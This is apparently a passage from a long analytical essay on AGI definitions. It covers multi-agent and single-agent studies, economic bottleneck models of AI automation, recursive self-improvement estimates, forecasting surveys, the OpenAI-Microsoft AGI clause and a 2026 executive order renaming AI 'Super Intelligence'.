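Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the news while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent needed to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

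Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of working steps, but the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, so some of the gain in finance may come from extra computation. They also propose a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. Their results fit this loosely. On the three of six tasks where the single agent's success rate was below 45%, the best team's gain ranged from 2% to 81%. How well the work can be divided seems to be a better predictor of whether a team will help.

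In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations. The multi-agent team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. With a shared limit on the tokens it could write, the team scored on average 28 points lower than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

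Yang and Shi disclose that this team had an unusual handicap. The coordinator never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and when it told its colleague to change a record, the colleague failed to follow the instruction exactly about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The result is therefore good evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against teams in general.

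Most of the teams in these experiments were also copies of one model, so the results are less informative about specialists with different training, which is the case that matters most to the dispute.

### A general model with specialised tools

A company can often use general and specialised systems together. A chemist can ask a language model about a protein, and the model can send the sequence to AlphaFold and explain what the resulting structure might mean for a drug. A language model with permission to run Stockfish can play superhuman chess.

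Both sides can cite this arrangement as evidence. A supporter of one general system would say that the language model does the important work, because it interprets the request, picks the tool and checks whether the result makes sense, while the tool is as replaceable as a calculator. A supporter of many systems would reply that AlphaFold made the difficult prediction, and that a small, cheap coordinator like the one in Belova and colleagues' proposal might have been enough to pass it on.

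Researchers could measure each part's contribution by testing a strong and a weak coordinator, each with and without the tool. In chess, the tool would account for nearly all of the performance, since copying its moves takes little skill. In a drug project, the coordinator might matter more, because an accurate structure of the wrong protein is useless. The answer would probably differ between jobs, so neither side is likely to be right in general.

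### What would settle the matter

A fair contest between general and specialised systems would give each entry the same total budget and the same tasks. The entries would be a single general model in a simple harness, a group of specialists with a router, and a general model with specialised tools. Independent judges would write the tasks after the builders had finished, including some that cross several fields. If the builders knew the tasks in advance, they could train a specialist for each one, and the contest would not measure the ability to deal with new problems.

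The comparison should include specialists trained from scratch and specialists adapted from a general model. If only the adapted ones outperform the general system, their success would still depend on general training.

The budget would have to cover labour as well as tokens. Engineers spend time connecting systems, correcting requests that went to the wrong model and updating one part when another changes. People may also step in when a task is going wrong, and a comparison that left out their hours would favour whichever system needed the most help.

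Training is the hardest cost to assign. If a general model costs $500 million to train and does a billion tasks, training costs 50 cents per task. If it does a hundred billion, training costs half a cent per task. The cost of a specialist adapted from that model should include a share of the training cost too, but the size of that share is partly an accounting choice, and it could determine which system is cheaper.

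## Can AI transform the economy while it still has gaps?

Every AI system on sale, general or specialised, leaves some work to people. Astra scored 41.4% on business workflows, and GraphCast can only forecast the weather. Whether such systems could cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution depends on how much the work left to people holds back the rest.

### A model of bottlenecks

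Economists often describe output as a combination of many tasks:

$$Y = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^{\,(s-1)/s} \right)^{s/(s-1)}$$

Y is total output, y is the amount of each task that gets done, and n is the number of tasks. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The formula is the generalised mean that Fourati applied to AGI scores, with p = (s − 1)/s. When s is close to zero, tasks can hardly replace each other. For example, a restaurant with unlimited soup and one waiter can serve only as many people as the waiter can reach.

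At s = 0.5, total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/y across tasks. Suppose people do one unit of every task, so output is 1, and AI then supplies unlimited amounts of half the tasks. For those tasks 1/y falls to zero, so the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles, assuming the people who used to do them find no other work. If they instead move to the remaining tasks and double the workforce there, the average falls to 0.25 and output quadruples. If AI takes over 90% of tasks, output rises to 10 if those people find no other work and to 100 if they move to the remaining tasks.

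| Elasticity s | Half automated, displaced workers idle | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, displaced workers idle | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 215 times | About 2,150 times |

These are upper limits, since no real AI produces unlimited output. The larger figures also assume that an accountant who becomes a nurse is as good at nursing as existing nurses. If displaced workers are half as productive in their new jobs, the gains at s = 0.5 fall from 4 and 100 to 3 and 55.

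When s is above 1, the bottleneck disappears. Suppose an economy has two tasks and the output of one rises ten-thousandfold. At s = 0.5, total output almost doubles, and further progress on that task can never raise it beyond twice its starting level. At s = 2, total output rises about 2,550-fold and can keep growing without limit, because people can use more of the abundant task in place of the scarce one.

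The result depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured well. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. Automating half the tasks without moving any workers multiplies output by about 1.8 at the bottom of that range and by about 100 at the top. This range is also only an approximate match for s, because the model needs the elasticity between tasks. *GATE* (2025), which presents a larger economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that a single constant value is a simplification and that the true value probably changes over time.

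### What weak links do to growth

History gives some reason to think that s is below 1. As farming and manufacturing became far more productive, their share of spending fell, and the share spent on services, which improved more slowly, rose. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and conclude that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

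In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls tasks that are hard to improve "weak links". We each have about 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones thinks AI could well speed up growth, but only after it has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

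In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti worked out how much particular kinds of automation would add to output. They measure the automated work by its share of spending, which is easier to observe than a share of tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at s = 0.5. Cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for roughly a third, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by 50% at s = 0.5, but only 18% at their preferred value of 0.3.

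These figures are based on the displaced workers staying idle. If those workers moved into all the other jobs and doubled the workforce there, while machines elsewhere produced the same as before, the gain at s = 0.5 would be 100% instead of 50%. A 100% gain is very large by the standards of economic policy, but the industrial revolution eventually produced a much larger one.

The speed of a rise in output matters as well as its size. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish a lasting rise in the growth rate from a one-off rise in the level of output, and point out that a big enough one-off rise looks like explosive growth while it is happening. If output quadruples over ten years, it grows by about 15% a year, but if that takes fifty years, it grows by less than 3% a year. A hundredfold rise over twenty years would mean growth of 26% a year, within Cotra's range of 20–30% for transformative AI, even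 though people would still be doing a tenth of the tasks.

Jones and Tonetti expect the change to be slow. They simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern for private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030. In that case, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

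In the slower simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. Long-run growth depends on whether those last few gaps close, but growth in the early decades depends on how quickly machines take over the work they can do.

Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and one input is shaky. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. If the true rate was half of what it reported, their minimum estimate for private business of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

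Weak links may also limit AI's benefits more than its dangers. Jones notes that damaging one link can break a chain, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm if a criminal used it against the financial system. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes transitions driven by weapons or surveillance, and an AI with large gaps might cause one of those long before it could double output.

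### Automating AI research first

The bottleneck model takes AI's gaps as given, but Bostrom suggested that a system good only at AI research might help to close them. Narrower automation would then come before AGI. Drexler's piecemeal automation of AI research and Karnofsky's PASTA also allow for this order.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that automating AI research is within reach because so much of it consists of short tasks. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he writes that many of these tasks would take a person a few hours. AI systems could manage tasks that take a person about 30 seconds in 2022, and tasks that take about 12 hours by early 2026. This is evidence that AI can automate many research tasks, but it is weaker evidence that AI can choose which experiments are worth running, which may take years of experience to do well.

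Even full automation of research would not guarantee an explosion. New ideas may get harder to find, or experiments may have to wait for computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The loop then has three links:

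- A more capable model increases the effective amount of research. Call the increase x for each extra point on the index.
- More research makes algorithms more efficient, so that developers need less computing to reach a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency eventually rises in proportion to research effort.
- More efficient algorithms raise the score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

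Progress sustains its own acceleration if one extra point leads, after a full turn of the loop, to more than one further point. With these estimates the condition is

$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1$$

so x has to be above about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues assess how close the industry is using a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear, so a fourfold gain works out at 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

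That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The threshold is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that it rises tenfold when every stage of development is counted. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would pass. But they also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would give only about 4% a point. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a note by two of the economists who worked on the calculation. They call it a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

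The loop could also speed up without producing the missing abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much more slowly at managing people. But they also describe how a narrow system used to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models keep learning from a few examples after release. That would fill the gap in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5, and one such discovery could matter more than many small gains in efficiency.

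AI research also has weak links. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the computing. If AI reduces the computing needed for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, overall efficiency would only double before progress stopped. Output also doubled when AI took over half the tasks at s = 0.5.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about getting past such limits. They combine the technical loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, with full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, growth becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. They say bottlenecks don't change this result if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Halperin also worked on Cunningham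 and colleagues' more cautious calculation. The two results are compatible, because the simulation shows what would follow once AI had automated software research, while the Cunningham calculation estimates how close AI is to sustaining its own progress.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. Outsiders therefore depend on what the companies disclose. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

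These figures all point the same way, but none measures how much faster research is going. Lines of code are an input, and a model may write more of them than a person would need. OpenAI's hundredfold rise shows that its researchers find the models worth running, but a share can grow a hundredfold from a very small base. The companies that sell these models also chose which figures to publish.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the benefit of speeding up one part of a process is limited by the parts that aren't sped up.

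METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that people's survey answers about their own productivity are unreliable. It also says that Anthropic overlooked the chance of AI research accelerating substantially before it was fully automated. A company that watched only for full automation could therefore miss such an acceleration.

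### Does research matter most?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will have its largest effects by automating ordinary work rather than research. They estimate that private and public research and development accounted for about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The rest came from sources such as more equipment, better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research.

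They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so they expect visible waves of automation across the economy before AI fully takes over science.

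Medical science suits their case better than AI research does, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. For AI research, they argue instead that progress needs computing power for experiments as well as good ideas. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. They calculate that if the elasticity between ideas and experiments in AI research is similar, a loop running on software alone would die out before making algorithms ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

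Erdil and Barnett's historical figures also come from a time when human researchers were scarce and expensive, so they don't show what research would contribute if it became a thousand times more plentiful. Most of the extra research might be wasted because of diminishing returns, or it might produce machines for the jobs they want to automate. Their argument is strongest as a prediction about revenue, because a company that invents something captures only part of its value, whereas one that sells a cheaper bookkeeping service gets paid straight away.

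If Erdil and Barnett are right, millions of people will see AI take over parts of their jobs before science speeds up dramatically, and voters will have time to react. If AI research is automated first, the largest changes could begin inside a few companies while employment figures look normal.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AGI is a useful milestone, and they expect AI's effects to take decades with or without it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products and the still slower work of reorganising firms around the products. Their main precedent is electricity, which brought factories little gain in productivity for nearly forty years after the first central power stations because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors.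 Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

AI can spread faster than electric motors did because it reaches customers over networks and computers they already have. But a hospital still has to decide who is liable for a machine's mistake, however good the software is.

Opposition can also slow the supply of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. Such delays need not reduce the eventual gain from AI, but they could stretch a quadrupling of output from ten years to fifty. Annual growth would then be ordinary, and AI would not count as transformative by the growth-rate test.

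### Evidence from 2026

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared what the two did afterwards.

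With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes to a program), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The fall from 180% to 30% somewhat exaggerates the loss. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't publish software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, so the fairer comparison is between 140% and 30%.

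Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code, combine changes and decide when a program is ready. Their results fit an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. With an elasticity this low, unlimited code raises a stage's output by only 26% if the stage depends equally on the code it receives and on people's own effort. But their model holds people's effort at the later stages fixed, like the column of the table in which displaced workers stay idle, so a firm that moved its programmers from writing code to reviewing it could do better.

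Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The researchers couldn't determine which, and they didn't study software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be. AI is most advanced in software, so its effects in other fields are probably smaller so far.

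Cunningham and colleagues summarise a survey of more than 5,000 executives, by Ivan Yotzov and others, that supports that guess. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The tools were much weaker for long stretches of the past three years, so the answers may understate what AI can do now. But the expected gain is far smaller than anything in the table of bottlenecks.

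Surveys of profit would be harder to interpret, because profits from AI can be low when its benefits are large, and vice versa. If every accountancy firm cuts its costs with AI and competition forces them all to cut their prices, customers get the gain and profits stay the same. A firm could also report higher profits only because it adopted AI before its rivals.

By September 2026, AI had greatly increased the amount of code people produced without a comparable rise in finished software. Weak links would produce this pattern, but so would the early years of a large change, while firms were still learning to use the tools.

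### Measurements that could settle it

The most useful figure for the research route is how much a slightly better model adds to research, which Cunningham and colleagues lack. A laboratory could randomly assign some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress after several months. It could also vary how much computing each team gets for experiments, to find out how far ideas can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, in which managers estimate how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

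Laboratories could also publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI models. Separate tests would be needed to check whether faster AI research leads to progress on abilities that models lack, such as durable learning, because higher programming scores wouldn't show this.

For the wider economy, researchers need to follow the same firms for years and link their use of AI to what they sell. In software, they could see whether releases catch up with commits as firms move people into reviewing and testing. In other industries, they could record what displaced workers do next, since in the model that determines whether the gain is twofold or fourfold.

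Spending would give a more direct test of s. As AI makes automated tasks cheap and plentiful, their share of spending should fall if s is below 1, and more should go to the remaining human work. If s is above 1, their share should rise, because customers would buy enough extra automated work to outweigh the drop in price.

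## How the definition changes forecasts, contracts and laws

Anyone who forecasts when AI will close its remaining gaps has to decide which gaps count. AI researchers' forecasts for human-level machines have differed by almost seventy years, depending on the question's wording. Wording can matter more in a contract or a law, because money and legal duties may depend on whether a system qualifies.

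### Every task or every job

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labour", which would exist when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt.

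The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation in 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. But in every edition that Grace and colleagues compare (2016, 2022 and 2023), full automation is forecast more than sixty years after HLMI.

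Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first forecast when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone picturing ordinary tasks. That is only a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by swapping the two introductions.

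The word "every" also makes the definition very hard to meet. Suppose a researcher thinks that each of 100 occupations has a 99% chance of being automatable by 2060, and that these chances are independent. Machines would then have a 37% chance of being able to do all 100 by that date, but a 74% chance of being able to do at least 99. Real occupations are not independent, since one advance may affect many of them, but a forecaster who allows a single exception could still give a much earlier date.

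The question format also made a large difference. Half of the respondents gave the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach a given percentage, and the other half gave the percentage for a given year. Both groups read the same definition, but the 50% date was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 for those who gave percentages.

Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 45% and 40%. The average is 60%, which puts the 50% date before 2040, but the median is 45%, which puts it after. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 answers using the median and a more flexible curve for each person, pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, and arrived at a 50% date of 2073. This is arguably a fairer summary than 2047, which people have quoted far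 more often than the date for full automation. But pooling the questions assumes that they describe the same event, and the respondents apparently did not think they did.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 50% date for HLMI moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for full automation to 2098. The gap between the two dates shrank from 69 years to 56, and AI Impacts still has no clear explanation for the gap.

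The results are new, but the researchers answered before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed, so the 2042 date doesn't show what they would say after seeing GPT-6 Astra. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, of whom about 10% replied, and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the date for the whole field would be somewhat earlier.

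### Other thresholds, other dates

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, avoids the word "every" by listing specific tests. Its question about "weakly general AI" requires one system that can pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and score highly on broad tests of knowledge and programming.

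In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. The model car task may account for much of the roughly four-year gap, since it is the only item on either list that involves handling physical objects. Neither list includes learning a job over several months, so a system could pass every test and still do a job poorly.

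The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition in the survey behind its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. An AI qualifies as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expected it by 2047.

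A newspaper that printed "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition and make the expected date look earlier than it is. If one person held both median views, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%). The overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, some years after 2050.

Scott Alexander forecasts AI's ability to do jobs separately from its use in them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 50% chance of it by 2034. He thinks there is an even chance that AI would actually be doing at least half of those jobs less than ten years later. Adding the two medians gives a rough date of 2044, though the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. The 2044 date would probably matter more to someone interested in office employment,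 and 2034 would matter more to someone worried about what an escaped AI could do.

| Forecast | Threshold | 50% date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Feasible, not necessarily adopted; no major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, 2023, occupations | The same for every occupation | 2116 | Feasible, not necessarily adopted |
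| AI Impacts, December 2024, tasks | As in 2023 | 2042 | As in 2023 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, occupations | As in 2023 | 2098 | As in 2023 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general" | One system passes four fairly easy tests | August 2028 | None on adoption |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | None on adoption |
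| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees; assumes this happens before 2100 |
| Alexander | Could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Ability only; he estimates adoption separately |

Some forecasters choose a milestone that comes before AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. People would still choose the experiments and manage the project. A date for the automated coder is therefore a forecast about one part of AI research, and quoting it as a date for AGI would be a mistake.

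Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, use a lower standard of quality. They collected more than 60,000 ratings in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. If recent trends continue, they expect AI to do most such tasks to a "minimally sufficient" standard by 2030, with a success rate of 88–97%. This could happen even if HLMI is decades away, because HLMI requires machines to do better than people at everything, including physical work.

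Superintelligence is a higher threshold than any in the table. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Someone who uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably could therefore misjudge the timing by a decade or more, based on these researchers' estimates.

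### Disagreements about words and about progress

We can find out how much of a disagreement is about words by asking the same group of people differently worded questions on the same date. Repeating a question later with the same wording can show how much opinions about progress have changed.

The AI Impacts surveys allow comparisons both between years and between questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the surveys as very similar from one edition to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Within the 2023 survey, the dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. On these figures, the choice of question made about five times as much difference as the year between surveys. The comparison over time is imperfect because the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues and the earlier one on two, but Grace and colleagues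 found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest.

Most comparisons in the news involve forecasts that differ in several ways at once. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews used an easier definition and a much smaller sample than the survey behind the 2042 forecast, and asked nearly two years later, after several generations of new models. We can't tell how much each of these differences affected the results, so we can't conclude that researchers brought their forecasts forward from 2042 to about 2028.

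Forecasts can also mislead when a prediction of what people will say is presented as a prediction of what will happen. In one early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best described the state of AI. The average expert expected 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. That is a different claim, because someone who was certain that the scenario would not happen, but that 23% of panellists would wrongly choose it, would also answer 23%. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the problem in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

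Other disagreements would remain even if everyone defined AGI the same way. The Millennium Prize Problems are a published list of famous mathematical questions, so people know fairly precisely what it would mean for an AI to solve one. But in a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites, a quarter of experts put the chance of this by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

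Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. Progress on this benchmark came about five years sooner than the experts had predicted, and disagreement about the meaning of "AGI" can't explain the error. This is a reason to suspect that their 2050 date for AGI is also too late, though not necessarily by a similar amount, because many jobs, unlike programming problems, don't have answers that a computer can check.

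Two people who give different dates for AGI could each predict something more specific, such as when an AI will be able to do a month of bookkeeping without help. If those dates agree, they were probably using "AGI" differently, but if one says 2028 and the other 2045, they disagree about the technology.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Forecasters can publish a separate date for each definition of AGI, but the parties to a contract need a single answer about whether it has been built. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) used the companies' public statements to trace one such contract. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it.

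OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, using the definition in its Charter. This gave one party to the deal the power to end the other's rights. The board was supposed to act for humanity rather than for investors, so OpenAI could argue that the board was the right body to decide. But the Charter's definition is so loose that the board could have defended either calling a given system AGI or denying that it was.

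In December 2024, The Information reported on a more precise test in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion.

Accountants can measure profit, but profit is a poor measure of what a system can do. An AI that earned OpenAI $20 billion a year would take five years to earn $100 billion. If a competitor released an equally good system and price cuts reduced the profit to $2 billion a year, the same AI would take fifty years. A very popular entertainment product could also pass the test without outperforming anyone at their job. The reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, so someone might have had to forecast sales before the money arrived.

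The test made more sense as protection for investors, who could expect their full return before the arrangement ended. But a system could also count as AGI under the contract because of how much money it could earn, even if nobody would otherwise call it AGI.

In October 2025 the companies changed the process again, requiring a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed the claim or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, because OpenAI could no longer end those rights on its own. However, the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, and the experts still needed a definition of AGI. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contract's definition had not changed, but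 they didn't include it in their statement.

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced terms based on dates. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in force, as did The Verge. When OpenAI's president said in September that he thought the company had reached AGI, Microsoft apparently had no contractual reason to dispute it.

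AGI worked badly as a trigger because a great deal of money depended on a judgement, and each company stood to gain from a different verdict. An outside panel reduced that problem but didn't make the definition any clearer. Calendar dates are much easier to apply, but they don't keep AGI from a commercial partner, as the original clause would have. Under the April terms, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's technology for another four years if AGI were built in 2028.

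The change is also weaker evidence against AGI as a legal concept than it may seem, because the companies renegotiated exclusivity and payments at the same time. They may have dropped the clause mainly because both wanted predictable income. A contract could still use a narrower trigger, such as a particular system completing a set of unseen tasks chosen and graded by an outside laboratory. That trigger would be clear to lawyers, but the tasks might be a poor measure of what the parties cared about.

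### "Super Intelligence" in American law

The US government recently changed its name for AI but not the legal definition. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order instructs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes.

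*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. Trump used the same definition in an earlier order on AI, published in the Federal Register (2025).

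The definition requires neither a minimum level of skill nor generality, so a program that recommends films or filters junk email is "Super Intelligence" in the government's current sense. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean almost the opposite. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the president as trying to rebrand AI with a term that already had a technical meaning. A federal report on "Super Intelligence" in hospitals may be about nothing more advanced than software for reading X-rays.

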